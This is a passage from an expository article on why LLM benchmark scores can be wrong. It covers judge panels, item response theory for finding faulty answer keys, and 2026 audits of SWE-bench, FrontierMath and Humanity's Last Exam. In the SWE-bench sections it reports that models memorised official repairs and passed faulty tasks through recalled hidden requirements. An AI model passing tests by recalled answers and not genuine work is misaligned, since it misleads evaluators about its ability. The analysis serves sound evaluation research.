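| MMLU (exam questions) | 17 | 23% |
| LLMBar (following instructions) | 5 | 37% |
| LLMEval² (mixed comparisons) | 5 | 21% |

If 17 judges each chose the better of two answers 70% of the time and made independent errors, their majority would be wrong only about 4% of the time. Independent errors would produce the majority's 23% error rate on MMLU if each judge were right about 59% of the time. Some judges may have been that weak, but shared mistakes probably explain part of the error rate. On Chatbot Arena, "wrong" means only that the panel disagreed with the human vote.

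Ba and colleagues also tried to predict which decisions were wrong without using any correct answers. Their risk score combines the judges' uncertainty with two other signals: how badly the rest of the panel predicts each judge's confidence, and how much swapping the order of the answers or rewording the rubric changes the verdict. On MMLU, 6.2% of the decisions in the lower-risk half were wrong, compared with 9.3% when they ranked decisions by a Dawid–Skene model's uncertainty. On Chatbot Arena, the figures were 19.5% and 22.2%. Varying the order and wording can expose a judge that favours whichever answer comes first, but not an error that all the judges make under every variation.

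An evaluator can add correlated errors to the model, but, as Lewis and Torgerson explain, each correlation uses up one of the free frequencies. For three graders, allowing every pair to have correlated errors on correct answers and on incorrect answers adds six unknowns to the original seven, while the verdicts still supply only seven free frequencies. The evaluator then needs more graders, more groups or outside knowledge, such as evidence that one grader never accepts a wrong answer.

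It also helps to choose graders that fail for different reasons. Hui and Walter thought it reasonable to assume that an X-ray and a blood test err independently, because they have unrelated bases, though their own example used two skin tests, for which independence is less obvious. For a programming task, the two graders might be a judge that reads the code and a set of tests that runs it. Two judges from the same developer would be more likely to make the same mistakes.

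### Ranking models from judges' verdicts

The score equation implies that a yes-or-no judge ranks models correctly, given enough items, if it is better than chance and its error rates are the same for every model. In *LLMs Judging LLMs*, Vossler, Xia and colleagues (2026) extend this to judges whose error rates change when they grade their own answers. They prove that the ranking is still identifiable from at least two judges and four models, provided each judge is better than chance and its error rates are otherwise the same for every model.

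The guarantee fails once the rubric has three or more levels. Suppose a judge marks 100 answers from each of two models as incorrect (0 points), partly correct (1 point) or correct (2 points). The judge may be perfect, or it may be harsh and mark half of the partly correct answers as incorrect and half of the correct answers as partly correct. Either way, it treats both models alike.

| | Judge's marks (incorrect / partly / correct) | True points if the judge is perfect | True marks if the judge is harsh | True points if the judge is harsh |
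|---|---|---|---|---|
| Model X | 40 / 50 / 10 | 70 | 0 / 80 / 20 | 120 |
| Model Y | 45 / 30 / 25 | 80 | 40 / 10 / 50 | 110 |

The same marks could come from a perfect judge, in which case Y is better, or from a harsh judge, in which case X is better, so even unlimited answers would not show which is better. Vossler and colleagues prove that such cases exist for every scale with three or more levels, whatever the number of judges. Yes-or-no marks avoid the problem, but the ranking then doesn't reflect any difference between partly correct and worthless answers.

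Some rankings on a longer scale are still reliable despite the theorem. If one model receives almost all top marks and another almost all bottom marks, few plausible judges would reverse their order. Vossler and colleagues therefore recommend varying the assumptions and checking whether the order changes. They used two deliberately imperfect judges, Claude 3.5 Haiku and GPT-4o mini, to grade 19 models on several benchmarks. When they allowed the judges' behaviour to vary strongly between models, the ranking on GPQA, a set of graduate-level science questions, kept a correlation above 0.95 with the original ranking. The correlation fell to 0.86 on the olympiad problems of Omni-MATH and to 0.77 on MMLU-Pro.

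They also compared ways of computing a 95% interval for each model's rank. The usual bootstrap, which resamples the items and treats the judges' marks as correct, produced intervals that contained the true rank for only 56% of models on GPQA and 37% on Omni-MATH. Intervals that allowed for uncertainty about the judges contained the true rank for 89% and 74%, still short of 95%. For Omni-MATH, the "true" ranks came from the same kind of judge with access to reference answers.

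### Many models on the same items

Several graders help to find errors in how a rubric is applied, but they are less useful when every grader uses the same wrong answer key. Comparing many models can reveal such a key. The usual tool is item response theory, which psychologists developed for human exams. In its common two-parameter form, the probability that a model's answer matches the key is

P(correct) = σ(a·(ability − difficulty)),

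where σ(t) = 1/(1 + e^(−t)) turns any number into a probability between 0 and 1. "Correct" here means that the grader accepted the answer. The number a, called the item's discrimination, measures how steeply the chance of success changes with ability.

| Model's ability compared with the item's difficulty | a = 1 | a = −1 |
|---|---|---|
| 2 units lower | 12% | 88% |
| Equal | 50% | 50% |
| 2 units higher | 88% | 12% |

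When a is negative, stronger models fail the item more often than weaker ones. A wrong answer key causes this. On the MMLU item about security properties, models that know the subject fail and some that guess pass.

Benchmarks commonly summarise a model by its average score. Truong and colleagues show that if this average contains all the information about a model's ability, the items can differ only in difficulty and must all have the same positive discrimination. A model that succeeds on one item is then more likely to succeed on any other, so no two items should be negatively correlated across models. Their method calculates each item's average correlation with the rest and sends the items with the lowest averages to an expert.

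They applied it to nine benchmarks, and experts reviewed the 50 most suspicious items in each. In the best case, 42 of the 50 items (84%) had a clear flaw. On GSM8K, the expert found 16 flawed items that an earlier revision had missed. DeepSeek-R1 ranked third from the bottom on GSM8K before revision and second from the top afterwards, so flawed items can make a strong model rank among the weakest.

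The flaws varied. A Thai exam item asked how many nouns a passage contains, and the correct option read "three" instead of "seven" because the scanning software confused the two similar-looking Thai numerals. In AIR-Bench, one prompt asked for a story about a scheming "bird", slang for a woman. Models that took the word literally got better marks for avoiding a harmful stereotype than models that understood the request.

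Grading faults are harder to find this way. If strong models tend to write "$7.00" and weak ones "$7", the popsicle item shows a negative correlation. If the format is unrelated to ability, the item only looks noisy. If every model writes "$7.00", scores on the item don't vary, so there is no correlation to compute.

Sound items can also correlate negatively when a benchmark measures more than one thing. For example, a safety test may contain dangerous requests that a model should refuse and harmless ones that it should answer. A model that refuses everything does well on the dangerous requests and badly on the harmless ones, so the two kinds can correlate negatively even if all the answer keys are correct. Truong and colleagues acknowledge that their signals are only as reliable as the assumption that a benchmark measures a single ability.

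Human exams often have thousands of test takers, whereas a benchmark may have results for fewer than 100 models, many of them closely related. Truong and colleagues found that precision rose as they added models and developers. They recommend 60 to 80 models from at least ten organisations.

### A ceiling for strong models

Land and Bikel (2026), in *Auditing LLM Benchmarks with Item Response Theory*, use a version of the model with two more parameters:

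P(correct) = c + (d − c)·σ(a·(ability − difficulty)).

Here c is the success rate of the weakest models (0.25 if they guess among four options, for example), and d is the rate the strongest models approach. On a sound item, d should be close to 1. If the key is wrong, the strongest models almost never match it, so d should be close to 0 and the curve falls as ability rises. Land and Bikel keep the parameter a positive, so a wrong key produces a low d rather than a negative value of a.

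They fit each item twice, once with d fixed at 1 and once with d fixed at 0, and rank items by how much better d = 0 fits the results. An item that is merely hard still fits d = 1, because some of the strongest models solve it.

Their data covered 114 models and 20,986 items from seven benchmarks. Four of the benchmarks involve choosing the best of several replies, and the other three are multiple-choice tests in science and mathematics. Of the 200 most suspicious items, excluding those on which either answer was defensible, 95% had a wrong label. Of the 874 items that fitted d = 0 better, 81% had a wrong label or no single best answer, compared with 3% of the rest. In one item, the reply marked as the better one said that women are expected to take the lead in Japanese business meetings.

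Most of the signal comes from strong models disagreeing with wrong answer keys. Ranking items only by how often the ten strongest models disagreed with the label gave 91.5% precision in the top 200. The method also depends on having many models. Precision in the top 100 was 98% with all 114 models and 97% with half of them, but 85% with 15 and 71% with seven.

A weakness of these precision figures is that people did not check all the items. GPT-5.4 decided which labels were wrong after reading strong models' arguments for both sides. Land and Bikel removed GPT-5.4 from the 114 models and got almost the same ranking of items, so its own answers did not drive the result. GPT-5.4 could still share a mistaken belief with the other strong models, and a correct label would then count as a confirmed error. When Land and Bikel reviewed the top items themselves, they found that GPT-5.4 sometimes endorsed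 a label where either answer was acceptable.

The difficulty is clear in the six GPQA items for which d = 0 was the better fit. One is about the ratio of silicon atoms in two stars. Its keyed answer is about 12.6, and the leading rival answer is about 3.9. Because experts had written and validated the GPQA keys, Land and Bikel treated them all as correct and counted these six items as false alarms. They suggest that weaker models guess on such items while stronger ones converge on a plausible wrong option. Response patterns cannot distinguish this from a wrong key, so someone has to work out the answer.

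A statistical model can also miss wrong keys when it excludes items with unanimous answers. Land and Bikel dropped 1,685 items from theirs because all the generative models gave the same answer, and an item that does not separate models provides no information about ability. Every model matched the key on most of these items, but on 27, every model disagreed with it. Those 27 are strong candidates for a wrong key, and Land and Bikel inspected them by hand.

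A model that matches unusually many wrong labels may have seen them in training or been tuned too closely to the benchmark. Skywork-Reward V2 Llama 8B, a reward model (a model trained to score other models' replies), agreed with 78% of the suspicious labels on the preference benchmarks, while other reward models agreed with about 38%. Whatever the cause, part of its high score came from answers that stronger models reject.

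### Why most items have to be sound

Item response theory has its own mirror image. If we reverse the signs of every model's ability, every item's difficulty and every a, the formula gives the same probabilities, because

(−a)·((−ability) − (−difficulty)) = a·(ability − difficulty).

The results fit two explanations equally well. The high scorers could be strong and a few items have wrong keys, or the high scorers could be weak and nearly all the keys are wrong. We therefore cannot tell from the results which end of the scale is strong.

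If a test has 100 yes-or-no questions and 80 of the answer keys are wrong, a model that answers everything correctly scores 20, and a model that guesses scores about 50. The models that appear stronger then fail the 20 correctly keyed questions more often, so an evaluator looking for negative values of a would flag exactly those 20 as faulty.

Land and Bikel's procedure depends on the same choice of direction. They first estimate ability from the 16,300 items on which success rises with a model's score on the other items in the same part of a benchmark, then examine all the remaining items. This keeps bad labels from distorting the ability scale, but it assumes that most labels are correct.

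This assumption is modest for most benchmarks, and an expert can test it by checking a small random sample of answer keys. It is less safe in specialised subsets where flawed items are common. In the "hard" chat section of RM-Bench, a benchmark for reward models, 32% of the items that Land and Bikel fitted looked mislabelled. If they had estimated ability from that section alone, the errors would have had far more influence on which models were rated strong.

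### Answers that stand until a critic finds an error

All these methods assume that every answer has a fixed true label, even if nobody knows it. *Benchmarking at the Edge of Comprehension* (Marro, Yu and colleagues, 2026) proposes a different rubric for problems too hard for people to mark. Its method, Critique-Resilient Benchmarking, counts an answer as correct unless a critic identifies a specific error and a verifier confirms it. This relies on specific errors being easier to check than whole answers in subjects like mathematics. For example, checking a counterexample to one step of a 50-page proof can be quick, even though verifying the whole proof may be infeasible.

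The procedure has four stages:

1. A model, called the benchmarker, writes a question and its own answer. The other models try to show that the question is ill-posed or the answer is wrong, and one confirmed objection removes the question.
2. Another model, the answerer, attempts the question.
3. The benchmarker accepts the answer or claims a specific error, such as a false step or a missing justification. The two models can then debate the claim.
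4. Models that took no part in the exchange vote on the claim. If they are not unanimous, a person decides.

The answerer wins if its answer survives, and the benchmarker wins if a claim succeeds or the answerer gives up. An ambiguous question like the one about Abraham's land should drop out at the first stage, because a critic can point to two readings with different totals.

Marro and colleagues tried this with eight models and 44 areas of mathematics. After the removal of faulty questions, they had 1,897 results, of which the answerers won 1,226. People had to settle only 61 claims. From the results they estimated each model's strength in both roles, using

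P(answer stands) = σ(answerer's strength − benchmarker's strength − extra difficulty of the question).

This resembles item response theory with a fixed at 1, except that the models write the items.

Marro and colleagues considered giving each model three strengths, for answering, writing questions and criticising answers, but they explain in an appendix why this fails. When an answer survives criticism, the question may have been easy, in which case the benchmarker should be rated lower as a writer and the answerer higher. Or the benchmarker may have missed an error in the answer, in which case it should be rated lower as a critic and the answerer's rating should not rise. Both explanations produce the same recorded outcome, so the outcome can't be used to tell them apart.

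If a benchmarker's writing and criticising strengths add up, the predicted results are the same whether it has 1.5 for writing and 0.5 for criticising or the reverse. Marro and colleagues therefore merge the two into a single benchmarker strength. This merged strength is identifiable once they fix the zero point of the scale, but it doesn't show whether a particular answer survived because it was right. With the two merged, the answerer's strength measures how well a model's answers withstand these critics, which is the same as correctness only if the critics miss few errors.

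Comparing critics could partly separate the explanations. If GPT-5.2 finds a real error in an answer that GPT-3.5 accepted, the difference is evidence about their relative skill as critics, however hard the question was. Marro and colleagues leave modeling these differences to future work. In their experiment, benchmarkers accepted 1,201 answers without a challenge, each on the opinion of a single model.

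The available checks are encouraging. The answerers' strengths correlate with their scores on three mathematics competitions at 0.82 to 0.85, though this covers only eight models. Marro and colleagues also used GPT-5.4 as a stand-in for the truth. Its judgments matched 88% to 96% of each model's critiques, while the share of correct answers ranged from 16% to 99% across models. Recognising an error therefore seems much easier than avoiding one, at least by GPT-5.4's standard.

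Marro and colleagues also looked for missed errors by comparing surviving answers to the same question. When two answers contradict each other, at least one is wrong, even if we don't know which. GPT-5.4 judged 160 of 3,779 pairs of answers (4.2%) to be incompatible. The rate was 14% to 18% for pairs that included GPT-3.5 and at most 0.4% for pairs of frontier models. They take this as a sign that critics will miss fewer errors as models improve. But two models that make the same mistake give compatible answers, so the low rate among frontier models could also mean that they share their remaining errors.

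## What changed when benchmarks were re-marked

Statistical patterns can point to suspicious items, but someone still has to examine each one to find out what went wrong. In 2026, auditors did this for several of the benchmarks that AI developers report most often. Their results help to test whether a low score reflects missing ability or faulty marking. If the marking was at fault, reviewers should find many items on which correct answers were marked wrong, and scores on those items should rise sharply after repair. Overall scores should barely change if the models lacked the ability, because most of the items they failed would be sound and need no repair.

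### Coding tasks that models kept failing

In the six months before February 2026, the best score on SWE-bench Verified rose only from 74.9% to 80.9%. To find out whether the remaining failures came from the models or from the benchmark, OpenAI selected the 138 of 500 tasks that its model o3 did not solve consistently in 64 runs. At least six software engineers reviewed each task independently, and another team rechecked any problem they reported.

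They found serious faults in 59.4% of the 138 tasks, or about 82.

| Finding | Share of the audited tasks | Approximate number |
|---|---|---|
| Narrow tests | 35.5% | 49 |
| Wide tests | 18.8% | 26 |
| Other serious faults | 5.1% | 7 |
| No serious fault found | 40.6% | 56 |

A narrow test accepts only one way of writing the fix, like the pylint tests that require a particular function name. A wide test checks for behaviour that the task description leaves out. In OpenAI's runs of the sympy task, models often fixed the one defect described but failed the tests for the other two.

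The 82 faulty tasks make up about 16% of the benchmark. If no model could pass them fairly, the highest fair score would be 83.6%, less than three points above the best score at the time. A model that scores 80.9% fails about 95 tasks, so faulty tests could account for most of its failures. But for a model that scores 40%, the faults that the engineers found could account for at most 82 of its 300 failures.

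Earlier reviewers had missed these faults. When OpenAI built the benchmark in 2024, three experts independently reviewed each of 1,699 candidate tasks, partly to remove tests that were too specific and descriptions that were too vague. About one in six of the 500 selected tasks still had a serious fault.

### Passing tasks that should be impossible

Models sometimes pass faulty tasks. GPT-5.2 passed 31 that OpenAI had judged almost impossible. In one of them, from the web framework Django, the tests require a new parameter called `edit_only`, which the description does not explicitly ask for. GPT-5.2's written reasoning included a parameter of that name, "maybe added around 4.1 or 4.2", which matches the Django release that introduced it.

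Luck is a poor explanation for so many passes. Suppose the 31 tasks are all among the 82 faulty ones, and a model that had never seen the official repairs had a 10% chance of guessing each hidden requirement. It would pass about 8 of the 82. Alternatively, the reviewers may have exaggerated the faults, and some of the tasks may have been merely hard.

OpenAI also tested directly for memorised repairs, which did not require judging how hard the tasks were. It had GPT-5 question GPT-5.2, Claude Opus 4.5 and Gemini 3 Flash about every task, and GPT-5 varied its approach over 15 turns. All three reproduced details of some task descriptions or official repairs. Given only the identifier of one task, Gemini supplied the new text pattern from the repair and the exact line numbers of the change.

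Hidden requirements in the tests affect models unequally. The tests reject many correct repairs from a model that has never seen the official repair, but accept a repair from a model that remembers it. The share of correct repairs that the tests accept therefore depends on what each model saw in training, and this difference can reverse a ranking.

The passes on faulty tasks also make a score harder to correct. Assuming the 418 tasks that OpenAI did not find faulty are sound, the corrected score is the share of them that a model passed. For a model that scored 80.9% overall, that share is about 97% if it passed none of the 82 faulty tasks, but only about 89% if it passed 31 of them.

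SWE-Bench Pro, which OpenAI had recommended as a replacement, has the same problem on a larger scale. The best score on its 731 public tasks rose from 23.3% to 80.3% in eight months. In July 2026, OpenAI published an audit in which an automated filter flagged 286 tasks based on their instructions, tests and models' attempts. AI agents investigated each flagged task several times, and a researcher then made the final decision, judging 200 tasks to be broken. In a parallel review, five engineers examined each flagged task and identified 249 as broken. OpenAI estimated that about 30% of the benchmark was broken and withdrew its recommendation.

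The best model's score of 80.3% means it passed about 587 tasks. If the engineers are right, at most 482 tasks are sound, so the model must have passed at least 105 broken ones. By the agents' count, it passed at least 56 broken ones.

Tests that check too little explain some of these passes. The engineers found that this was the main fault in 9.4% of the benchmark, or about 69 tasks, where an incomplete repair can pass. But even if the model passed all 69, it also passed at least 36 tasks with a different main fault, mostly overly strict tests or misleading or incomplete instructions. The model may have guessed what those tests required or remembered the official repairs, or the engineers may have judged some workable tasks to be faulty.

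The evidence on memorisation is mixed. In February, OpenAI found fewer and milder signs of it in SWE-Bench Pro than in SWE-bench Verified, and no model reproduced a complete fix. But Ganhotra (2026) points out in *Stop Over-Trusting AI Coding Leaderboards* that when OpenAI launched GPT-5.5 in April, it attached a note about evidence of memorisation to its SWE-Bench Pro score. Anthropic included a similar footnote in its release of Claude Opus 4.7.

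The audit only partially identifies the best model's accuracy on the sound tasks, which could be anywhere from 70% to 100%. If the model passed all 249 tasks that the engineers called broken, it passed 338 of the other 482, but if it passed only 105 of the broken ones, it passed all 482. Anyone with the model's result on each task could calculate the exact figure from a list of the broken tasks. Ganhotra objects that OpenAI published its findings about both benchmarks but no labels for individual tasks. Outsiders therefore cannot use OpenAI's judgements to recalculate the scores or check whether the leading models' ranking would change.

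### Questions written by experts

Software tests written for another purpose can cause grading errors, but errors are also common in questions that specialists wrote for a benchmark. FrontierMath consists of original mathematics problems, most of which would take a researcher hours or days to solve. The model submits a short program that returns its answer. Epoch AI's *FrontierMath Tiers 1-3 (v2)* describes an update of 12 June 2026 that addressed errors in 42% of the problems.

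| | Problems before the update | Corrected | Removed | Problems after the update |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Tiers 1–3 | 300 | 123 | 5 | 295 |
| Tier 4 | 50 | 12 | 7 | 43 |
| Total | 350 | 135 | 12 | 338 |

The hardest tier lost 14% of its problems, while the other three together lost less than 2%. This may mean errors in the hardest problems are more difficult to repair, though 7 problems are too few to be sure.

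The 42% figure does not measure how much the errors lowered scores, because the changelog does not record how many of them made the benchmark reject a correct answer. If all 147 did, a perfect solver would have scored 58% on the first version. If most were wording mistakes that a mathematician could ignore, the errors lowered scores much less.

*Don't over-update on FrontierMath results* reports that the first problem published as a public sample, about a conjecture of Artin's on primitive roots, made no sense as stated, and that apparently nobody had reported this before. After a reader noticed the mistake, the problem's author confirmed that a formula was wrong. Only twelve of the 338 problems are public. Keeping the rest private protects them from memorisation, but it also means far fewer people can catch their errors.

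Estimates of the error rate in Humanity's Last Exam vary with what the auditors count. FutureHouse, which builds agents for searching the scientific literature, noticed errors in the exam's chemistry and biology questions while testing its agents on them. Scale AI, one of the exam's makers, then did its own checks and reported an error rate of 18%.

*HLE-Verified* (Zhai, Wang and colleagues, 2026) examined all 2,500 questions in two stages. In the first, outside experts judged each question, its answer and its reference solution, and several models attempted each question eight times. Internal reviewers weighed the experts' opinions against the models' answers and accepted 668 questions without changes. In the second stage, two teams of experts independently proposed repairs to the questions that seemed fixable, and models suggested further repairs. Internal experts then chose the final versions,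 producing 1,143 revised questions. The remaining 689 are unresolved because deciding them would require unavailable expertise, an outside authority or an assumption that the question does not state.

Only 27% of the exam passed unchanged. Not all of the other 73% was marked wrongly, since some revisions affected only the reference solution, which plays no part in scoring. Questions were left unresolved more often in subjects where correctness is harder to verify. Among the questions that did not pass unchanged, reviewers were uncertain about roughly two thirds to three quarters of the answers in physics, engineering and the humanities. In mathematics, they judged 37% of such answers wrong and 60% right.

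The scores give a better idea of how many repairs affected the marking. GPT-5.2 gained 9.95 points on the whole set and 38.04 points on the questions whose wording or answer had changed. If its score on the other questions stayed the same, the changed questions make up 9.95/38.04, or about 26%, of the set. The same calculation gives 26% for four of the other six models in the table below, and 24% and 29% for the remaining two.

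The next table shows accuracy in percent on the text-only questions, averaged over five attempts. The last column is calculated from the others, assuming that repaired questions make up 26% of the set.

| Model | All questions, original | All questions, revised | Repaired questions, original | Repaired questions, revised | Other questions |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gemini 3 Pro | 40.4 | 48.2 | 19.0 | 48.9 | 48 |
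| Claude Opus 4.6 | 39.0 | 46.8 | 20.0 | 50.2 | 46 |
| GPT-5.2 | 33.4 | 43.3 | 14.4 | 52.5 | 40 |
| Claude Opus 4.5 | 30.0 | 38.8 | 14.2 | 48.2 | 36 |
| Qwen3-Max | 30.0 | 38.2 | 14.2 | 48.5 | 36 |
| DeepSeek-V3.2 | 24.9 | 36.4 | 7.9 | 47.5 | 31 |
| Grok 4.1 Fast | 19.9 | 29.0 | 8.3 | 43.1 | 24 |

Every model gained 30 to 40 points on the repaired questions, as expected if faulty marking had lowered their scores. There is still some evidence that the models are also weak, because even after the repairs no model answered half of the whole set correctly.

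On the whole set, the models kept their order, except that Claude Opus 4.5 moved slightly ahead of Qwen3-Max, with which it had been tied. On the repaired questions alone, GPT-5.2 rose from third to first, but its lead over Claude Opus 4.6 is only 2.3 points, and with at most about 650 repaired questions, each score has a sampling error of about 4 points. For some models, the gains in the article's text also differ slightly from those in its table (for DeepSeek-V3.2 on the whole set, 10.8 points in the text and 11.5 in the table), so small differences mean little.

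Another remedy is a smaller, cleaner exam. HLE-Diamond, a refined version of Humanity's Last Exam, has 1,000 questions, half on reasoning and half on knowledge. Artificial Analysis' *Intelligence Benchmarking* includes it in the company's main index of model intelligence and lists the original exam among its legacy evaluations. A model may score higher on the new version because the answer keys are better or because the remaining questions are easier, and the two scores alone are not enough to tell which. A language model still checks each answer against the key, so grading errors remain possible.

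### Repairs that change the difficulty

The last column of the *HLE-Verified* table shows that some models score much higher on the repaired questions than on the others. Grok 4.1 Fast answers about 24% of the other questions correctly and 43% of the repaired ones, while DeepSeek-V3.2 gets 31% and 47%. Gemini 3 Pro's two figures are nearly equal. If the repairs had only corrected the marking, and the faulty questions had been as hard as the rest, every model's two figures should be close.

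The faulty questions that reviewers repaired may have been easier from the start, because reviewers could repair a question only if they could work out the right answer. They put the ones they could not settle in the unresolved group. The other questions in the comparison probably include that group, and any wrong answer keys still in it lower every model's score.

The repairs may also have made questions easier. Adding a missing condition may reveal which method to use. One chemistry question originally contained molecular masses that no solution could satisfy. Supplying consistent values makes the question fair but also changes it, so the models are no longer answering the question they failed.

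The models' part in the review is harder to rule out as a cause. If several models give the same wrong answer and their agreement persuades the reviewers to adopt it, the new key counts that answer as correct. Scores would rise on exactly the repaired questions. Zhai and colleagues limited this risk by using model answers only as supporting evidence and leaving the decision to experts. But reviewers who see eight attempts by each of several models may find them hard to disregard.

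Zhai and colleagues measured the gap between the models' stated confidence and their actual accuracy. On the repaired questions, this calibration error fell from 63 to 28 for GPT-5.2. The error would fall if the model had been confident, correct and wrongly marked, but also if the new answers merely matched the ones the model already favoured, so the drop does not show which of these happened.

A correction can depend on the choice of standard, as it did for one repaired question about speculative decoding. This technique speeds up a language model by having a draft model propose words that a target model accepts or rejects. The question was what the expected acceptance rate is when the same model does both jobs. The original answer was slightly less than 1, because graphics processors use different routines for the two jobs and the results differ by tiny amounts. The revised answer is exactly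 1, which is right for the algorithm in theory, but an engineer checking a real system could reasonably defend the original.

Evaluators can separate better marking from easier questions by analysing changes to the answer key separately from changes to the wording. If only the key changed, they can re-mark the answers that models gave before the audit, and any change in the score comes from the marking alone. If the wording changed, the models have to answer again, and the gain combines better marking with any change in difficulty. *HLE-Verified* records which parts of each question changed, so other researchers can calculate the gain from each kind of repair. Evaluators can also test a model that was not used in the repairs, although it may still make the same mistakes as the models that were.

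### A model that exposed errors in its own exam

A model's rejected answer sometimes leads experts to find a mistake in the answer key. For *TheoPhysEval*, Chandra, Mahajan and colleagues (2026) collected 50 unpublished physics problems from specialists. A typical problem would take a leading expert about a day or less. To avoid using a language model as a judge, they gave every quantity a value and asked for numerical answers. This greatly reduced the risk that the grader would reject a correct formula written in another form, but the experts' solutions could still be wrong.

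At first, OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra seemed to have made several mistakes. When Chandra and colleagues consulted the specialists, they found subtle errors in the original solutions, and Astra's answers agreed with all the corrected ones. Its final score with web access was 49 out of 50. Each corrected solution was worth two points, a large share of Astra's six-point lead over the second-placed agent, which used Claude Opus 5.5.

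This fits the earlier calculation that errors in the key can cause most of a very strong model's mismatches. The remaining failure may not be a clear mistake by Astra either. None of the five agents solved the problem, which asks for an equation that would produce a given curve, and Chandra and colleagues acknowledge that the expected solution plays on the wording.

The experts who corrected the solutions knew what Astra had answered, so their corrections were less independent than if they had re-solved the problems without seeing its answers. Some contributors had also originally used AI tools to solve their problems. If a tool and a tested agent made the same error, the agent's answer would match the key and nobody would have a reason to recheck the solution.

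Chandra and colleagues describe rechecks that began with Astra's apparent errors. They report that Astra, with web access, solved every problem that any other agent solved. We would expect this pattern if Astra were the best agent, but we would also see it if Astra had matched a wrong answer key on some problem and a weaker agent had lost the point for a correct answer.

An automated analysis after the final runs found two more problems whose descriptions did not specify a convention. Chandra and colleagues widened the answer key to accept every convention the agents had used. This is fair to the five agents in the study, but a later agent's answer could still be marked wrong if it uses another reasonable convention.

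### What an audit of failures misses

Most audits begin with items that models failed, because those are where a false rejection can occur. This is an efficient way to find overly strict marking, but it leaves false acceptances in place. Suppose experts re-mark every rejected answer without error and nobody checks the accepted ones. The score rises by the share of answers that were correct but rejected, θ(1 − q1), and becomes

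p + θ(1 − q1) = θ + (1 − θ)(1 − q0).

The new score equals the true accuracy only if the grader never accepts an incorrect answer or the model never gives one. Otherwise it is too high, and it can be further from the true accuracy than the original score was. The three explanations of a score of 0.60 appear again in the next table.

| True accuracy θ | Sensitivity q1 | Specificity q0 | Score before the audit | Score after re-marking only the rejected answers |
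|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.60 | 1.00 | 1.00 | 0.60 | 0.60 |
| 0.75 | 0.80 | 1.00 | 0.60 | 0.75 |
| 0.50 | 0.90 | 0.70 | 0.60 | 0.65 |

In the last row, the experts find 5 correct answers among the 40 rejected ones and raise the score to 0.65. The true accuracy θ is 0.50, so the correction increases the error. The experts would find the same 5 if θ were 0.65 and the grader had accepted no incorrect answers. An audit of rejected answers can therefore distinguish between some hypotheses, but in general it gives only an upper bound on true accuracy.

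Experts can estimate how many accepted answers are incorrect by checking a random sample of them. In the last row, 15 of the 60 accepted answers are incorrect, so a random sample of 20 would include about 5 incorrect answers. If the experts check 100 accepted answers from a larger test and find no errors, up to about 3% of the accepted answers could still be incorrect, by the rule of three.

OpenAI's audit of SWE-bench Verified left out the 362 tasks that o3 solved consistently. The two main kinds of fault it recorded, narrow tests and wide tests, both reject correct work. The 82 faulty tasks it found are therefore a minimum for the whole benchmark, and the 59.4% rate applies only to the tasks that o3 had trouble with. The full set of 500 probably contains fewer than the 297 faulty tasks that this rate would imply, because a task with a serious obstacle is more likely to be among those o3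 failed.

The later audit of SWE-Bench Pro did look for tests that let incomplete repairs pass. Agents named this as the main fault in 4.1% of the benchmark's tasks and engineers in 9.4%, their largest disagreement about any category. False acceptances seem easier to overlook, even when reviewers have a category for them. The audit also gave no detailed review to 445 of the 731 tasks, because its first filter had not flagged them.

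Reviewing only the items that one model failed can also distort a comparison between models. Suppose A and B each answer 80 of 100 items correctly. The tests wrongly reject 10 correct answers from each, always on items that the other model passes, and accept no incorrect answers, so both score 70. If an auditor reviews everything that A failed and repairs the faulty tests, A rises to 80 and B stays at 70. Each repair is correct, but A now leads by 10 points even though B is equally accurate. Reviewing every item that at least one of the models failed would avoid this.

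The *HLE-Verified* reviewers avoided part of the problem by examining every question. They may still have looked more closely at some questions than others, because the models' attempts were used partly to highlight questions where the models' answers differed sharply from the key. The reviewers would have been less likely to notice a wrong key that matched the models' answers.

### Auditors with an interest in the result

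Several auditors had a stake in the scores. OpenAI had ranked its own models on both of the coding benchmarks it rejected. Epoch AI discloses that OpenAI also funded FrontierMath and has exclusive access to a subset of the problems. *HLE-Verified* comes from Alibaba and its Qwen team, whose own model is in the table. One of the two coordinators of *TheoPhysEval* works at Google DeepMind, which develops one of the models tested.

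OpenAI's rejection of SWE-Bench Pro on 9 July 2026 drew the most direct accusation. Sina's *双标?! 刚被 Grok4.5 反超，OpenAI 立刻推翻自己曾经主推的 AI 编码基准* (2026) reports that Grok 4.5, from Elon Musk's xAI, had just overtaken OpenAI, and that critics accused OpenAI of changing the test because it could not accept losing.

That motive could explain the timing, but it is little evidence of whether the tasks are broken. Anyone can confirm that the pylint tests import a function the description never names. The overall 30% figure is harder to check without labels for individual tasks, so readers have to rely more on OpenAI's judgement. In its February audit, the company also reported memorisation by its own models, which did not help their reputation.

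The other two audits show no obvious sign of favouritism. Qwen3-Max gained 8.2 points from the revision of Humanity's Last Exam, less than GPT-5.2 or DeepSeek-V3.2 did. Google's Gemini 3.8 Flash solved 34 of the 50 physics problems with web access and came third, well behind the models from OpenAI and Anthropic.

Auditors can also skew the overall results by choosing which benchmarks to check, even if they label every item correctly. A developer has more reason to audit a benchmark on which its models do badly than one on which they lead. If developers audit only the benchmarks on which their models do badly, errors that favour their models may remain in the others.

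Ganhotra argues that every leaderboard should come with an audit trail reporting who reviewed the items, what they removed, any hidden requirements in the tests, the precautions against memorisation and the remaining uncertainty. If part of the benchmark is cleaner than the rest, the developer would publish a second score for that part. He wants the same rule for companies' internal benchmarks. When OpenAI launched GPT-5.5, it reported 73.1% on a private coding test called Expert-SWE, compared with 68.5% for GPT-5.4, but disclosed nothing about the test's composition or how it was vetted. Outsiders therefore cannot tell whether the model lost the other 26.9% through its own errors or through faulty marking.

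## Changing the rubric while the answers stay fixed

Auditors can correct a wrong answer key by working out the right answer, but they can't prove by calculation that a rubric gives a criterion the wrong weight. Researchers can still measure how much the rubric affects the scores by having the same grader mark the same answers under two versions of it and comparing the results.

Because the answers are identical in both gradings, a score change larger than the grader's usual variation between runs must come from the new rubric. Suppose a model scores 0.60 under the old rubric and 0.70 under the new one. The old rubric could be too strict, if the model's true accuracy θ is 0.70, or the new one could be too lenient, if θ is 0.60. The experiment shows that the new rubric raised the score by 10 points, but not which rubric is better.

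### Splitting bundled criteria

In *Are We Grading Properly?*, Dixit and Hosseini (2026) ran this experiment on medical benchmarks. Many of the criteria bundle several requirements under a phrase such as "at least one of the following" or "all of the following". Dixit and Hosseini split each bundle into separate criteria, divided its points equally among them, and left the rest of the rubric unchanged. They then had the same judge regrade the same replies.

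The next table shows how splitting affects an invented criterion that is worth 6 points and lists three things.

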